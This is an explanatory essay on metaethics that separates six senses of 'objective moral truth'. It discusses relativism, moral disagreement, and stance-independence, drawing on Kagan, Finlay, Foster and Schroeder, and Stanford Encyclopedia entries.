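# Six meanings of "objective moral truth" and how they confuse moral debate

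## What can it mean to call a moral truth objective?

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims mean, whether any of them are true, and what would make them true. Whether euthanasia is acceptable is a question for ethics, while metaethics deals with whether any answer to that question could be a fact. Much of the dispute in metaethics, and a good deal of moral argument outside philosophy, is about whether objective moral truth exists. The word "objective" has several meanings here, and people who give opposite answers may have different ones in mind.

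The National Humanities Center's *Do People Actually Believe in Objective Moral Truths?* (2010) opens with two disagreements that illustrate the ordinary idea of objectivity. In the first, two people disagree about whether 7,497 is a prime number. The question has a single right answer (it is not prime, because it is divisible by 3), and anyone who says otherwise is mistaken. In the second, one person finds caterpillars disgusting and another calls them a delicacy. Few onlookers would insist that one of them must be wrong.

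To call a moral truth objective is to say that it is like arithmetic rather than taste. But arithmetic differs from taste in more than one way. Whether 7,497 is prime has the same answer for everyone, and that answer would stay the same even if everyone came to believe the opposite. These two features go together in arithmetic, so nobody needs to say which one "objective" refers to, but a moral truth can have one without the other. People also expect things of moral truths that they don't expect of arithmetic, such as giving a reason to act to someone who does not care.

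### A moral claim and its status

"Slavery is wrong" is a moral claim. "It is objectively true that slavery is wrong" adds a claim about what sort of truth the first one is, if it is a truth at all. People can accept either claim without the other. *The Many Moral Realisms* (Sayre-McCord, 1986) illustrates this with a spoof television interview in which a reformed realist confesses to having chanted "The Nazis were really bad" when no one was around. Philosophers who don't believe in moral facts say such things too, and Sayre-McCord observes that they work hard to show that their theories allow them to say everything a decent person would. So an abolitionist can deny that there is objective moral truth and still condemn slavery without reservation. Defenders of slavery who appealed to divine law believed in objective moral truth and thought it supported their position.

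A person can believe that there is an objective moral truth without claiming to have found it, just as someone who has never tried to factor 7,497 can be certain that the question has a right answer. Garnett, in *Is Morality Relative?*, recalls that he was once a relativist because he thought that denying relativism meant claiming to possess the one true morality, which seemed arrogant. If anything, objectivity makes knowledge less secure. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* notes, facts that do not depend on what people think are the ones that everybody could get wrong.

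### Sentences that can be true, and two ways to deny moral truth

A sentence is truth-apt if it can be true or false. "Nyx is a black cat" is truth-apt, and so is the false sentence "the earth is a cube", but "shut the door" is not. "Slavery is wrong" seems to be truth-apt too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) starts from the appearance that moral claims purport to report facts, and describes a moral realist as someone who thinks that they do and that some of them are true.

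One can deny this at either step. A. J. Ayer denied the first. In 1936 he held that "Stealing money is wrong" states nothing that could be true, as if the speaker had said "Stealing money!!" in a tone of special disapproval. Philosophers call views of this kind non-cognitivism, and the versions on which moral sentences voice attitudes expressivism. These views are attractive because disapproval certainly exists, and they don't have to posit wrongness as well.

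A theory like Ayer's has trouble with the grammar of moral sentences. Someone with no opinion about slavery can assert "If slavery is wrong, then investing in a slave ship is wrong," so the first half cannot be an outburst of disapproval. Yet "slavery is wrong" has to mean the same thing there as it does on its own, or nobody could add "slavery *is* wrong" and conclude that the investment is wrong too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on anti-realism calls this kind of evidence a major and perhaps insurmountable challenge to such a theory. Later expressivists promised a logic of attitudes that would meet the challenge, but Finlay (2007), in *Four Faces of Moral Realism*, judged that they had not yet produced one.

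Error theorists deny the second step. They grant that moral sentences make claims but hold that those claims are never true. Atheists take the same view of "God loves you", which they think makes a claim that is untrue because there is no God. J. L. Mackie and, later, Richard Joyce held that nothing is morally wrong, not even slavery. On their view nothing is morally right either, so the theory does not justify slavery. Error theory and non-cognitivism are often grouped together, but nobody can consistently hold both about the same sentence, since a sentence that makes no factual claim cannot make a false one.

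The word "true" separates these camps less well than it once did. On a deflationary theory of truth, calling a sentence true does little more than assert it again. An expressivist who accepts such a theory and says that slavery is wrong can therefore also say "it is true that slavery is wrong." In *Defining Moral Realism*, Foster and Schroeder (2022) describe how, as deflationism gained support in metaethics, the two sides could no longer state their difference by asking whether moral sentences can be true, and had to look for other terms.

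Many philosophers think that some moral sentences are true but don't call their truth objective. A diamond is made of carbon whatever anyone thinks about it, but it is worth $1,000 only because people value it at that. If the wrongness of slavery is like the diamond's price, then "slavery is wrong" can be true, and people can know that it is, even though its truth depends on them. So philosophers can agree that moral sentences can be true or false and still disagree about whether moral truth is objective. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Objectivity* (1998) explains that the philosophers Crispin Wright and Michael Dummett look for differences in objectivity even between claims that are all capable of truth.

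### Unbiased judgement

People very commonly call a referee or a scientist objective for judging without favour or prejudice, but this meaning has no bearing on whether a moral truth is objective. Dasgupta (2025), in *Objectivity as a Normative Notion (Twice Over)*, calls it objectivity of method and sets it aside with the example of a square. A person's values may influence how they measure the square, but its being a square does not depend on those values. A blog post, *Clarification on the subjective/objective dichotomy when talking about morality* (2020), gives the example of a parent too fond of a son to believe he is a bully. The parent's belief is biased, but the bias has no effect on whether the son is a bully.

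We have good reason to distrust a planter's verdict on slavery if the planter lived off slave labour, but that bias doesn't explain what makes slavery wrong. It is also a mistake to infer that a question has an objective answer because the person judging it is impartial, since a scrupulously fair judge at a pie contest is still judging taste.

### Why "moral realism" is no clearer

It might seem safer to drop "objective" and ask people whether they are moral realists. Philosophers do not agree on what that means either.

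Sayre-McCord offers a semantic definition, on which realism about any subject consists of two theses: the claims in question, taken literally, are true or false, and some of them are true. "Nothing more," he adds. He deliberately leaves out independence from minds, because psychological facts depend on minds and that is no reason to stop being a realist about psychology. His definition therefore includes views that many people would call the opposite of realism. A relativist, for example, may hold that killing in self-defence is forbidden to you if your society's code forbids it. Such a person believes in facts about what you may do, and so, as Kagan puts it in *Answering Moral Skepticism*, "seems to be a realist".

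An ontological definition is about what exists. It requires that there be moral facts, involving such things as obligations or goodness, and that moral claims describe those facts and owe their truth to them. Finlay complains that the semantic definition neglects the rest of the debate, and he distinguishes four "faces" of realism, from the weakest to the strongest:

- **Semantic.** Do moral claims have truth-values that do not depend on the attitudes people take towards those claims? Expressivists such as Mark Timmons say no.
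- **Ontological.** Do moral claims aim to describe moral facts, and do they ever succeed? Joyce says that they aim and always miss. Hilary Putnam thinks they can be true without describing any moral facts. The winner at musical chairs is whoever is sitting at the end of a properly played game; there is no prior fact about who the winner is for the game to detect. Moral claims, on Putnam's view, are likewise true because a correct way of solving practical problems leads to them.
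- **Metaphysical.** Are the moral facts independent of what anyone's attitudes are, or would be under any conditions? Michael Smith says no, because he grounds what people ought to do in what they would want if they were fully informed and coherent.
- **Normative.** Does morality have authority over people whatever they desire? T. M. Scanlon and Russ Shafer-Landau say yes. Finlay puts Philippa Foot and Paul Bloomfield on the other side, with a warning that the fit is loose, although both count as realists on the first three questions.

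Someone who says "I am a moral realist" could be answering any of these. Foster and Schroeder imagine themselves arguing about whether moral realism is true, when both accept that "wrong" simply means "fails to maximize happiness". Mark thinks this makes realism true. Jen says it doesn't, because she follows Thomas Nagel in reserving "realism" for values that are objective in their own right and not by reduction to some other kind of fact. They have no actual disagreement, since they would reach the same verdict on slavery if given the same evidence about slavery and happiness. Wright wrote that a philosopher who announces that she is a realist about ethics has probably, for most audiences, "accomplished little more than to clear her throat", which seems fair.

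### Six uses of "objective"

Foster and Schroeder doubt that anyone could fix the meaning of "moral realism" once and for all, because philosophers dispute every word that might define it. They think it is enough to settle on terms that suit the conversation at hand. The same approach works for "objective". Six of its uses are worth distinguishing, with "slavery is wrong" as the example for each. In the table, a "standard" is the rule or measure by which people judge an act right or wrong, such as a society's code or the total of well-being.

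| Use | What "it is objectively true that slavery is wrong" then claims | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|
| Universal reading | One and the same moral standard is correct for everyone, and slavery violates it. | There is no standard that is correct for everyone, or there is one and it permits slavery. |
| Group-relative reading | The code of some group, say the speaker's society, forbids slavery, and a member who thinks otherwise is mistaken. | The group's code permits slavery. |
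| Stance-independent reading | Slavery is wrong, and its wrongness does not depend on anyone's attitudes or beliefs about the matter. | Slavery is wrong only because somebody disapproves of it, or it is not wrong. |
| Consequence reading | Slavery does a certain thing to something measurable: it increases suffering, say, or lowers well-being. | Slavery does not have that effect. |
| Reason-giving reading | Everyone has a reason not to keep slaves, including a slaveholder who profits from it and does not care. | Somebody has no such reason, because nothing they want supplies one. |
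| Undefined use | Nothing definite beyond "slavery is wrong". | Nothing, until the speaker says what would count. |

These claims call for different kinds of inquiry. A historian can find out whether a society's code forbade slavery, and evidence about how enslaved people lived bears on whether slavery increases suffering. An error theorist can accept both findings and deny only that they are moral truths. No survey or measurement would settle whether a single standard is correct for everyone, or whether an indifferent slaveholder has a reason to stop. Disagreement between societies about slavery does not settle these questions either, since people also disagree about matters where nobody doubts that there are facts.

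The group-relative reading belongs on the list, even though relativists usually present themselves as opponents of objectivity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* defines their view as one on which moral truth is relative to "the traditions, convictions, or practices of a group of persons". An individual can still get the group's code wrong, and that is sometimes all a speaker means by "objective". The universal and stance-independent readings need separate rows because a person can accept stance-independence and reject a single standard for all. For example, someone might believe that different castes have different duties, whatever anyone thinks about it.

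In *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity*, Douglas (2013) finds that all uses of "objective" in the philosophy of science share the rhetorical force of "I endorse this and you should too". When a speaker has no definition to offer, that force may be all the word contributes.

A person can also consistently call moral truth objective in one sense but not in another. *Are there objective values?* answers no to its title question if the question is whether acts have intrinsic moral properties, but yes if it is whether people objectively have reasons to condemn those who break promises.

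The count of six is provisional, and other authors distinguish the senses differently. Meaningness, a website about meaning, lists four, one of which is "demonstrable by science". In *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism*, Luke Muehlhauser numbers the senses according to whose minds the truth may depend on. R. M. Hare thought that "objective" and "subjective" had "introduced nothing but confusion into moral philosophy", as quoted in the blog post *Objectivity vs Subjectivity* (2025).

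According to a notice in the *Harvard Law Review*, the legal philosopher Matthew Kramer (2007) separates six conceptions of objectivity in law. They overlap only partly with the six above. Kramer's list includes impartiality and truth-aptness, for example, but omits consequences and reasons to act. The closest match is his treatment of mind-independence. *Objectivity and the Rule of Law*, a review of his book of the same title, explains the two senses he distinguishes. Something is mind-independent in a weak sense if its existence does not depend on any particular individual's thinking, and in a strong sense if it does not depend on any group's thinking either. Most general legal norms are independent only in the weak sense. They last as long as judges and other officials collectively maintain certain attitudes towards them, but one person's belief that the law commands killing children at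 midnight does not make it law.

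## Does it mean true for everyone, or can it mean true for a group?

A slaveholder who thinks slavery is permissible can be mistaken under both the universal reading and the group-relative one. His own opinion doesn't decide the question under either, and for many people that is enough to call the answer objective. The readings differ in whether the answer applies to everyone or only to members of his society.

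### Three things people call universal

Someone who calls a moral truth universal may mean that one standard applies to every agent, that the claim is true no matter who assesses it, or that everyone accepts it. "It is wrong to torture children for fun" seems to have all three features, so the differences between them are easy to miss.

Tilley (2000), in *Cultural Relativism*, defines two kinds of relativism. According to agent relativism, an act is right if it accords with the norms of the culture of the person who performs it. Suppose that an Aztec priest sacrifices a captive and that Aztec norms approve. Then "the priest acted rightly" is true, even when a Spaniard says it. People from different cultures are judged by different standards, but everyone who assesses this act should reach the same verdict. According to appraiser relativism, what matters is the culture of the person making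 the judgement. The Spaniard may then judge the priest, and everyone else, by Spanish norms, but his verdict is true only relative to those norms.

A universalist, in Tilley's sense, thinks that at least some moral judgements are universally valid. If "lying is wrong" is valid for Europeans, he explains, no European can dismiss it as shorthand for "lying is wrong when Africans do it" or as true only relative to Asians. A judgement is universally valid if nobody can dismiss it in either of these ways.

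Being accepted by everyone is also different from being true for everyone. A reader of the website AskPhilosophers had a friend who argued that there must be objective moral truths because everyone agrees that killing and eating babies is wrong. Cholbi (2016) replied that this agreement proves only that there is a consensus. He added that a consensus can still be evidence of truth, as when scientists accept a claim after testing it by recognised methods.

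The strength of the evidence depends on how people came to agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral relativism mentions that versions of the Golden Rule appear in the *Analects* of Confucius and in Buddhist texts, and that prohibitions on lying and stealing may be common to many otherwise different societies. A universalist can say that all these people noticed the same truth, while a relativist can answer that they adopted these rules because people living together anywhere need them.

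Even complete agreement would not refute relativism. If every society came to forbid slavery, a relativist could still hold that slavery is wrong in each society because its code forbids it, and that it would be permissible in any society that changed its code. Kagan observes that the societies could have had other codes. Tilley counts realistically imaginable human cultures along with actual ones, so that accidental agreement among actual societies doesn't settle the question. A standard could also be correct for everyone even if no society had ever worked it out.

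### Exceptions and circumstances

People often take "universal" to mean "without exception", and so think a single justified lie disproves universal moral truth. The Christian apologist Tim Barnett avoids the word "absolute" for this reason. In *Why I Don't Speak about Absolute Truth* (2016), he imagines a German family hiding Jews when Nazis come to the door. He thinks the family should lie, and that anyone else in their situation should too. He says that truth is relative to the situation, but that no individual or culture gets to decide what it is.

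His position is universal in both senses that concern truth. It applies to everyone in that situation, and he thinks it is true no matter who judges it. Someone who believes that lying is always wrong, even to the Nazis, also has a universal standard. They disagree about ethics, but neither has conceded anything to relativism.

A universal standard can also give different people different duties. If you have made a promise and your neighbour has not, you have an obligation your neighbour lacks, even though the same principle about promises applies to both of you. Kagan concludes that relativism is interesting only as the claim that the most basic principles vary. Two societies might show respect in different ways while agreeing that people deserve it. They might take opposite views of the death penalty because one believes it deters crime and the other doesn't.

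The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) describes how societies with the same basic principles could reach opposite verdicts on polygamy if their conditions differ. For instance, a society that has lost many of its men in war might permit polygamy for the sake of widows, while a society with equal numbers of men and women might forbid it out of the same concern for people's welfare. To tell whether two moral codes differ in basic principles, one has to ask whether they would still differ if both societies had the same circumstances and the same beliefs about the facts.

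### Everyone on Earth, or everyone anywhere?

"Everyone" may mean all human beings or all intelligent beings, and an argument for the narrower claim may not support the wider one. Aristotelians argue that human nature makes virtues such as courage and justice necessary for a good life. If they are right, these virtues set a standard for humans, but creatures with a different nature might need different virtues. Kantians try to derive morality from practical reason alone, so their conclusion, if it follows, should hold for any being that can reason. Tilley limits his universalism to human agents and explicitly excludes other rational beings.

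The widest scope appears in *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, a post by Wei Dai, who finds all of the following possibilities plausible:

1. There are facts about what preferences one should have, and most intelligent beings in the multiverse share similar preferences because advanced civilisations tend to discover those facts.
2. There are facts about what everyone should value, and most intelligent beings can discover them and find them motivating, but only with a part of their minds. They end up with some shared moral values and some values of their own.
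3. There are no facts about what everyone should value, but there are facts about the right way to turn emotions, drives and vague moral intuitions into preferences.
4. There are no facts of that kind either. Each person who thinks long enough about what they want will still arrive at a stable answer, and can reasonably call it their morality.
5. Reflection doesn't settle down. Where it leads could depend on whether you drank a cup of coffee before you started. Agents that are already rational can still have "real values".
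6. There are no normative facts at all, including facts about what is rational.

The first possibility combines a prediction that most intelligent beings, including alien civilisations, *do* come to prefer the same things with a claim about what any of them *should* prefer. Wei Dai allows for exceptions to the prediction, such as an occasional "paperclip maximizer", an agent that cares only about how many paperclips there are. A commenter pointed out that aliens might come to share preferences merely because they evolved under similar pressures, which wouldn't require any fact about what to prefer.

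Wei Dai's six possibilities are rival hypotheses about what morality is like, not six meanings of "objective", and Wei Dai mostly sets aside debates about what ordinary moral language means. Someone who uses "objective" to mean "true for all intelligent beings" still has to find out whether any moral claim is. Wei Dai calls the third possibility "relativist", but under it what you should value depends on the emotions and drives you start with, not on a group.

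Who counts as "everyone" affects where a view falls on the list. One commenter suggested that there might be facts about what humans should value, though none about what all intelligent beings should value, and that most humans would share these values once their preferences were consistent. Wei Dai regarded this as a subdivision of the fourth or fifth possibility. The commenter considered the difference substantive, and it surely is for anyone arguing about slavery among humans. Someone with this view could truthfully say both "there is one morality for everyone" and "morality is relative to our species".

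### How one claim can be true in one society and false in another

A universalist can accept that societies have different moral codes. Metaethical relativists also hold that the truth of moral judgements, or their justification, is relative to a group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on relativism gives the example "Polygamy is morally wrong", which may be true relative to one society and false relative to another. This isn't a contradiction, because on this view the sentence is neither true nor false until we specify a society. In *Relativism*, Stojanovic compares this to motion. The Eiffel Tower is at rest relative to the Palais de Chaillot and moving relative to the sun, and there is no further question of whether it is moving absolutely.

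Kagan takes the most common view to be that a moral code belongs to a society when enough of its members accept it, even if they are not unanimous. Similarly, Spanish grammar in Mexico has definite rules because Mexican speakers largely agree in how they speak, even though few could state the rules and some would dispute a detail. If members of a society are too divided on a moral question, the relativist may say that the society's morality has no answer to it, or that whatever the code does not forbid is permissible.

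A visitor who says "polygamy is wrong here" may only be reporting the local code. Anyone can agree with that report, even someone who thinks the code is mistaken, so universalists have no reason to deny it. Members of the group who tell each other "polygamy is wrong for us" are usually also endorsing the code and telling one another how to behave. Relativists need this stronger use because they hold that the code settles what its members ought to do, and a description of the code doesn't establish that.

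Stojanovic uses the example of female genital mutilation. A society may accept and even require the practice, but showing that the norms requiring it are an admissible set of *moral* norms takes a further argument. Relativists can decline to give that argument. Gilbert Harman, one of the best-known relativists, neither asserted nor denied that some moralities are objectively better than others. A relativist may therefore hold that no acceptable code permits genocide, though this raises the pressing question of whether the limits on acceptable codes are themselves relative.

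Agent relativism also contains a seemingly universal principle, which is that everyone ought to follow the code of their own society. Tilley defines cultural relativism as the view that every moral judgement is relative to a culture, but his definition does not count this principle as a moral judgement. Without some such exemption, the principle would be a counterexample to the view. The principle is also less tolerant than its admirers hope. Kagan points out that if a society's code required its members to kill outsiders, the principle would imply that they ought to do so.

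Philosophers of language distinguish two accounts of how a moral sentence depends on a moral code. Suppose Ana's society forbids polygamy and Ben's permits it. Ana says "polygamy is wrong" and Ben says "polygamy is not wrong."

- **Contextualism.** The content of the sentence shifts with the speaker, as the content of "I am hungry" does. Ana has said roughly that polygamy is wrong by her society's code, and Ben that it is not wrong by his.
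- **Relativism about truth.** Ana and Ben are talking about one and the same claim. That claim is true when we assess it by the code of Ana's society and false when we assess it by the code of Ben's.

A moral relativist doesn't have to choose between these theories of language. Stojanovic distinguishes them from the metaphysical thesis that there is no single true morality, which could be true even if nobody had words for right and wrong. Harman defended that thesis and said it was not a theory about what people mean.

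### Can a community's view be objective?

The legal philosophers Jules Coleman and Brian Leiter have a scale on which something can be objective even if it depends on what a community thinks, though many people find this odd. They ask how what *seems* right relates to what *is* right, and distinguish subjectivism from three grades of objectivity.

| Position | What makes a judgement right | Who can be mistaken | Example |
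|---|---|---|---|
| Subjectivism | It seems right to the person judging. | Nobody | Whether an ice cream is tasty |
| Minimal objectivity | It seems right to the majority of the community. | An individual or a minority | Whether a style of dress is fashionable |
| Modest objectivity | It would seem right to people judging under ideal conditions. | Everyone, as things are now | Whether an object is red |
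| Strong objectivity | How things are, however they seem to anyone | Everyone, even under ideal conditions | What scientists try to discover about the world |

On the usual group-relative reading, a moral code holds because the group's members accept it, which makes it minimally objective. Fashion is objective in the same sense, because a man can be wrong that his jacket is in fashion, but it makes no sense to suppose that everyone is wrong about what is in fashion. Kagan cites fashion as something that is not objective, in the sense that requires facts to be independent of minds. Both sides agree about how fashion works and differ only in whether they call it objective.

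Coleman and Leiter, who developed the scale for law, doubt that minimal objectivity fits the way people argue about morality. People who argue that torture is wrong do not usually do so by showing that most of their community thinks it is. This doesn't prove that moral facts go beyond the community's view, since people may argue as if there were such facts when there are none. But the relativist still has to explain why people talk about moral facts as if they did go beyond it.

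Modest objectivity may seem a good compromise for morality because it allows a whole community to be wrong. It includes the theories Cholbi mentions, on which a moral claim is true only if unbiased and fully informed observers would believe it. For colour, we can specify the ideal conditions as decent white light and normal eyes. For morality, people would probably accept accurate information and impartiality, but the choice of any further conditions is itself open to moral dispute. Modest objectivity also leaves open whether moral truth is universal. If ideal judges from every society would agree, there is one standard for everyone, though whether such a standard would have to be independent of everyone's attitudes is a separate question. If Ana's society and Ben's would still disagree under ideal conditions, the result is a more demanding sort of relativism.

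### Belonging to two groups

Kagan imagines someone who is an American, a Hindu and a member of the Mob. The codes of these groups will conflict, and the relativist has to say which one this person ought to follow. It could be the code of the largest group, the smallest, or the one the person identifies with most. Perhaps only the points all three codes share are binding. Or perhaps the Mob is not the sort of group that has a moral code in the relevant sense. Kagan finds none of these answers obvious and leaves the matter open.

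Travel raises a similar problem. "When in Rome, do as the Romans do" makes the code depend on where a person is, but most relativists seem to think it depends on which group the person belongs to, so a Roman abroad is still bound by Rome's code.

A relativist can accept some conflict between the codes of the groups a person belongs to. If your religion forbids abortion and your nation's code permits or even requires it, you may face a dilemma that has no solution, and people who reject relativism also believe in moral dilemmas. It seems harder for a relativist to accept that something has to determine which groups count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on relativism points out that the choice of group is itself a morally significant question, and that there is no objective way to divide humanity into the relevant groups. A relativist who wanted to rule out the Mob because its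 code is vicious would need a standard that does not come from the Mob.

One way to avoid the problem of overlapping groups is to make moral truth relative to each individual. But the group-relative reading is a kind of objectivity because an individual can be wrong about the common code, and this approach removes that possibility.

### The reformer

Suppose a society's moral code permits slavery, and a reformer there says slavery is wrong. If the code determines what is right for its members, the reformer seems to be mistaken and the slaveholders correct. Many people reject relativism for this reason alone.

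Relativists have two replies, both in Kagan's chapter. One is that the reformer may be correcting a misunderstanding of the code. People can be wrong about what their own rules imply, just as most speakers of a language can be wrong about a point of grammar. Before the American Civil War, opponents of slavery could appeal to values their society already held, and a relativist can say that those values condemned slavery even while the law and most citizens allowed it. On this version, the truth depends on the code's fundamental standards, not on what people think the code says.

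This works only if the society's fundamental standards condemn slavery. If even those standards support it, Kagan offers the other reply, that the reformer's claim is false when she makes it but becomes true if she changes enough minds to change the code. A grammatical error can become correct in the same way, once enough people adopt it.

That explains how reform can succeed, but not how it can be an improvement. Slavery violates the society's code only after the change. To say that the new code is *better*, one needs a standard that covers both periods. If members of the reformed society are appraiser relativists, they can use their new code as that standard and judge their ancestors by it. But their ancestors could have condemned the reform by the old code with equal justification.

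A relativist may instead say that the binding standards are those that reasonable and well-informed members of the society would accept. The reformer could then be right when everyone around her is wrong. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on relativism asks why only members should count, if their acceptance has authority because they are reasonable and well-informed. If all reasonable and well-informed people count, the view moves back toward a universal standard. Harman's proposal, which bases morality on agreements within a group, avoids this shift but has a different weakness. If a few powerful members dictated the terms, the others may have been prudent to agree, but a dissident can fairly ask why their agreement should bind anyone morally.

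### Do the two societies disagree?

On the contextualist account, Ana and Ben only seem to contradict each other when she says that polygamy is wrong and he says that it isn't. Each has said something true about their own code, like two people on the telephone, one saying that the sun is shining and the other that it is raining. This is awkward for relativists, because most of them argue for relativism as the best explanation of moral disagreement. G. E. Moore made a similar objection in 1912 to the theory that moral claims report the speaker's own attitudes.

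Kagan traces the difficulty to the content of moral codes. Suppose one society's code permits white lies and another's forbids all lies. Neither code appears to be limited to its own society's members, so at face value each makes a claim about everyone. Relativism implies that both claims are false, because white lies are permissible for some people and forbidden for others. Relativists can avoid this by saying that every code contains a hidden restriction to its own members. But then every code is correct, whatever its basic principles, and no two societies can disagree about those principles.

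Relativists respond in several ways:

- Some locate the disagreement in attitudes. Ana opposes polygamy and Ben accepts it, so they may be unable to agree on a common policy even though both of their statements are true. This gives them something to quarrel about, at the price of conceding that neither has said anything false.
- Relativists about truth can say that Ana affirms the very claim that Ben denies. By any one code, at most one of them is right. That comes closer to the ordinary idea of disagreement, though it still allows that neither has made a mistake.
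- Others accept that people take themselves to be contradicting each other and say that people are wrong about this. Relativism is then a proposal about how we ought to think of morality, and its defenders can no longer claim that it captures what people already believe.

Ordinary belief may be less uniform than the objection assumes, since experimenters have found that people more often treat a moral dispute as having one right answer when they think the disputants share a culture. The objection is strongest against contextualism and has little force against a relativist who is willing to revise how people think.

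### Does disagreement show that no moral truth is universal?

The best-known argument against universal moral truth, in its shortest form, is that societies disagree about morality, so there is no single correct morality. This is a bad argument. Some societies have believed that the earth is flat, as Kagan notes, and we conclude that they were wrong, not that the earth's shape varies from one society to another.

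J. L. Mackie, an error theorist who argued against moral facts, granted that disagreement in science does not show that there are no scientific facts. But he argued that moral disagreement has a different source. He thought that scientists disagree because their evidence is inadequate, while moral codes differ because people live differently. In his example, people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round. He found this more plausible than the idea that societies have been trying to perceive objective values and mostly perceiving them badly.

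Mackie's explanation is plausible for many customs, but it leaves open whether there are moral facts. People might approve of monogamy because they practise it, and monogamy might still be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on disagreement therefore concludes that his argument establishes less than he wanted. If ways of life explain our moral beliefs well enough, those beliefs give us less reason to posit moral facts, but that isn't evidence that there are none.

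For a more direct argument one has to add a premise about knowledge:

1. If there are universal moral truths, people can come to know them in favourable circumstances.
2. So people in favourable circumstances should tend to agree about them.
3. On many moral questions, people would go on disagreeing even in the best circumstances that humans could hope for.
4. So on those questions there are no universal moral truths.

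People who look at the evidence about the earth's shape come to agree, so the flat earth is not a counterexample to this argument. A universalist can reject the first step and say that we can't know some moral truths, but few want a morality that nobody can know. Most universalists challenge the third step, saying that moral disputes often rest on disputes about facts, that self-interest makes people resist views that condemn their own behaviour, or that people haven't reflected enough. Derek Parfit thought it was too early to give up on agreement, because people have pursued secular moral reasoning for a relatively short time.

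Some researchers have looked for disagreement that would remain after all this. Richard Brandt studied the Hopi and reported in 1954 that some of their basic moral attitudes differed from those of white Americans in ways he could not trace to different factual beliefs. Certain kinds of violence are more common among white people in the American South than in the North, and in the 1990s Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett attributed this to a "culture of honor" that permits harsh responses to minor insults. They suggested that it came from settlers from herding societies, where a man with a reputation for violent retaliation was less likely to lose his cattle to thieves. John Doris and colleagues argued that better information would probably not remove this difference, but they called the conclusion tentative. We don't know what Northerners and Southerners would think about insults after long and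 systematic reflection. Kagan is more sceptical, and thinks there is far less evidence than people assume that societies differ in their most basic principles.

Philosophers are a better test in one way, because they have the time and training to reflect, and they still disagree about what makes acts right. But they also disagree about free will and about whether numbers exist. Russ Shafer-Landau finds it implausible that there are no facts about such matters merely because the disputes are intractable. Philosophers also dispute relativism, so a relativist who infers from persistent disagreement that there is no universal truth seems to undermine relativism too. Some relativists accept this and say that their theory is true only relative to some frameworks. The others have to explain why reason can resolve a dispute about the nature of morality but not a dispute within morality.

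So disagreement alone settles very little, and the stronger argument depends on a prediction about ideal circumstances that nobody can check. Even if that argument succeeds, it does not show that moral truth is relative to groups, because error theorists and non-cognitivists can accept its conclusion as readily as relativists can. Disagreement within a society is also a problem for the group-relative reading, which requires each society to have its own moral code. If Southerners disagree with one another about honour as sharply as they do with Northerners, there may be no Southern code for moral truth to be relative to.

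## Does it mean true whatever anyone thinks or feels?

Suppose every society on earth came to approve of slavery, and still did after long reflection. Someone who says slavery would still be wrong means that approval doesn't affect whether it is wrong. This is the stance-independent reading of "objective".

In 2025, the realist who opened an online debate about whether morality is objective explained objectivity by contrasting having arms with the tastiness of ice cream. You have arms whatever anyone thinks or feels about it, but ice cream may be tasty to you and not to me without either of us being wrong. On this definition, moral realism is the view that some moral truths are like the fact that you have arms. Tastiness is an imperfect contrast because it both depends on attitudes and varies from person to person. A diamond's price also depends on attitudes, but it can be the same for every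 buyer.

Academic philosophers usually have this reading in mind. *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity* (Hopster 2017) reports that some of them treat it as the default, and that some use "moral realism" and "moral objectivism" interchangeably. Russ Shafer-Landau, who defends realism, took the term "stance-independence", now the realists' favourite, from Ron Milo. Most realists would reject Milo's own theory, which derives moral facts from the choices of imaginary people negotiating a contract.

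### Rea's and Enoch's definitions

Foster and Schroeder quote two more careful definitions. Michael Rea's has two conditions. First, moral properties, such as being a wrong action, must exist, and some actual things must have them. Second, when something has a moral property, it must not follow that anyone has beliefs about which things have that property, whether anything does, or what it takes to have it.

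This condition rules out a theory on which slavery is wrong because people believe it is, but not one on which slavery is wrong because most people hate it, since people can hate slavery without having any beliefs about wrongness. Rea himself says the condition captures only part of what philosophers mean by mind-independence.

Under David Enoch's definition, a normative statement is objective only if its truth about an action doesn't depend on any attitude that those judging the action, or people around them, take towards it. Nor may its truth depend on the "attitudes, desires, and the like" of the person who acts or of anyone in that person's environment. Taken literally, this is too strict. Riding off on a neighbour's bicycle is wrong if the neighbour minds and fine if the neighbour doesn't, so the wrongness depends on the attitude of someone in the rider's environment. Enoch surely doesn't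 want to count that as a failure of objectivity.

### Dependence on minds and dependence on judgements

The bicycle example shows why "mind-independent", a common name for this reading, is the wrong label. Cruelty is wrong partly because of what the victim feels, and feelings are in the mind. If objective moral truths had to be independent of minds altogether, hardly any theory of ethics would allow for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on anti-realism points out that utilitarians base obligation on happiness and Kant based it on what one can will, and both are mental.

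Hewitt (2008), in *Normative Qualia and a Robust Moral Realism*, replaces "mind-independence" with "judgment-independence". On her definition, a realist thinks that something other than our normative judgements makes those judgements true or false. These judgements include attitudes that people reveal only in their behaviour. Pain can then be part of what makes cruelty wrong, as long as the pain's badness doesn't depend on anyone judging it bad.

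The same philosopher, now writing as Sharon Rawlette, builds a theory on this distinction in *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*. It holds that pleasant experiences are intrinsically good and unpleasant ones intrinsically bad, and that everything else is good or bad through the experiences it leads to. People often judge a situation by imagining it and noticing how they feel. Rawlette thinks those feelings don't determine whether the situation is good or bad, because what counts is how it feels to be in it. On this view, suffering on a plantation is just as bad even if the planter feels content when he pictures the place and the people working there have come to believe they deserve to suffer.

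Sharon Street and Christine Korsgaard object that pain is bad only because of our attitude towards it. Korsgaard notes that lying down or taking a tranquilliser makes pain less horrible because you stop fighting it, although the sensation hasn't changed. Rawlette agrees that pain has two parts, since some people on morphine, and some who have had lobotomies, still feel the sensation but no longer feel that it is bad. Her opponents say that these patients are merely no longer disposed to avoid it. She replies that people sometimes pull away by reflex without feeling pain, and that newborn babies seem to feel pain before they can plan to avoid anything. She concludes that the patients have lost a felt quality of badness.

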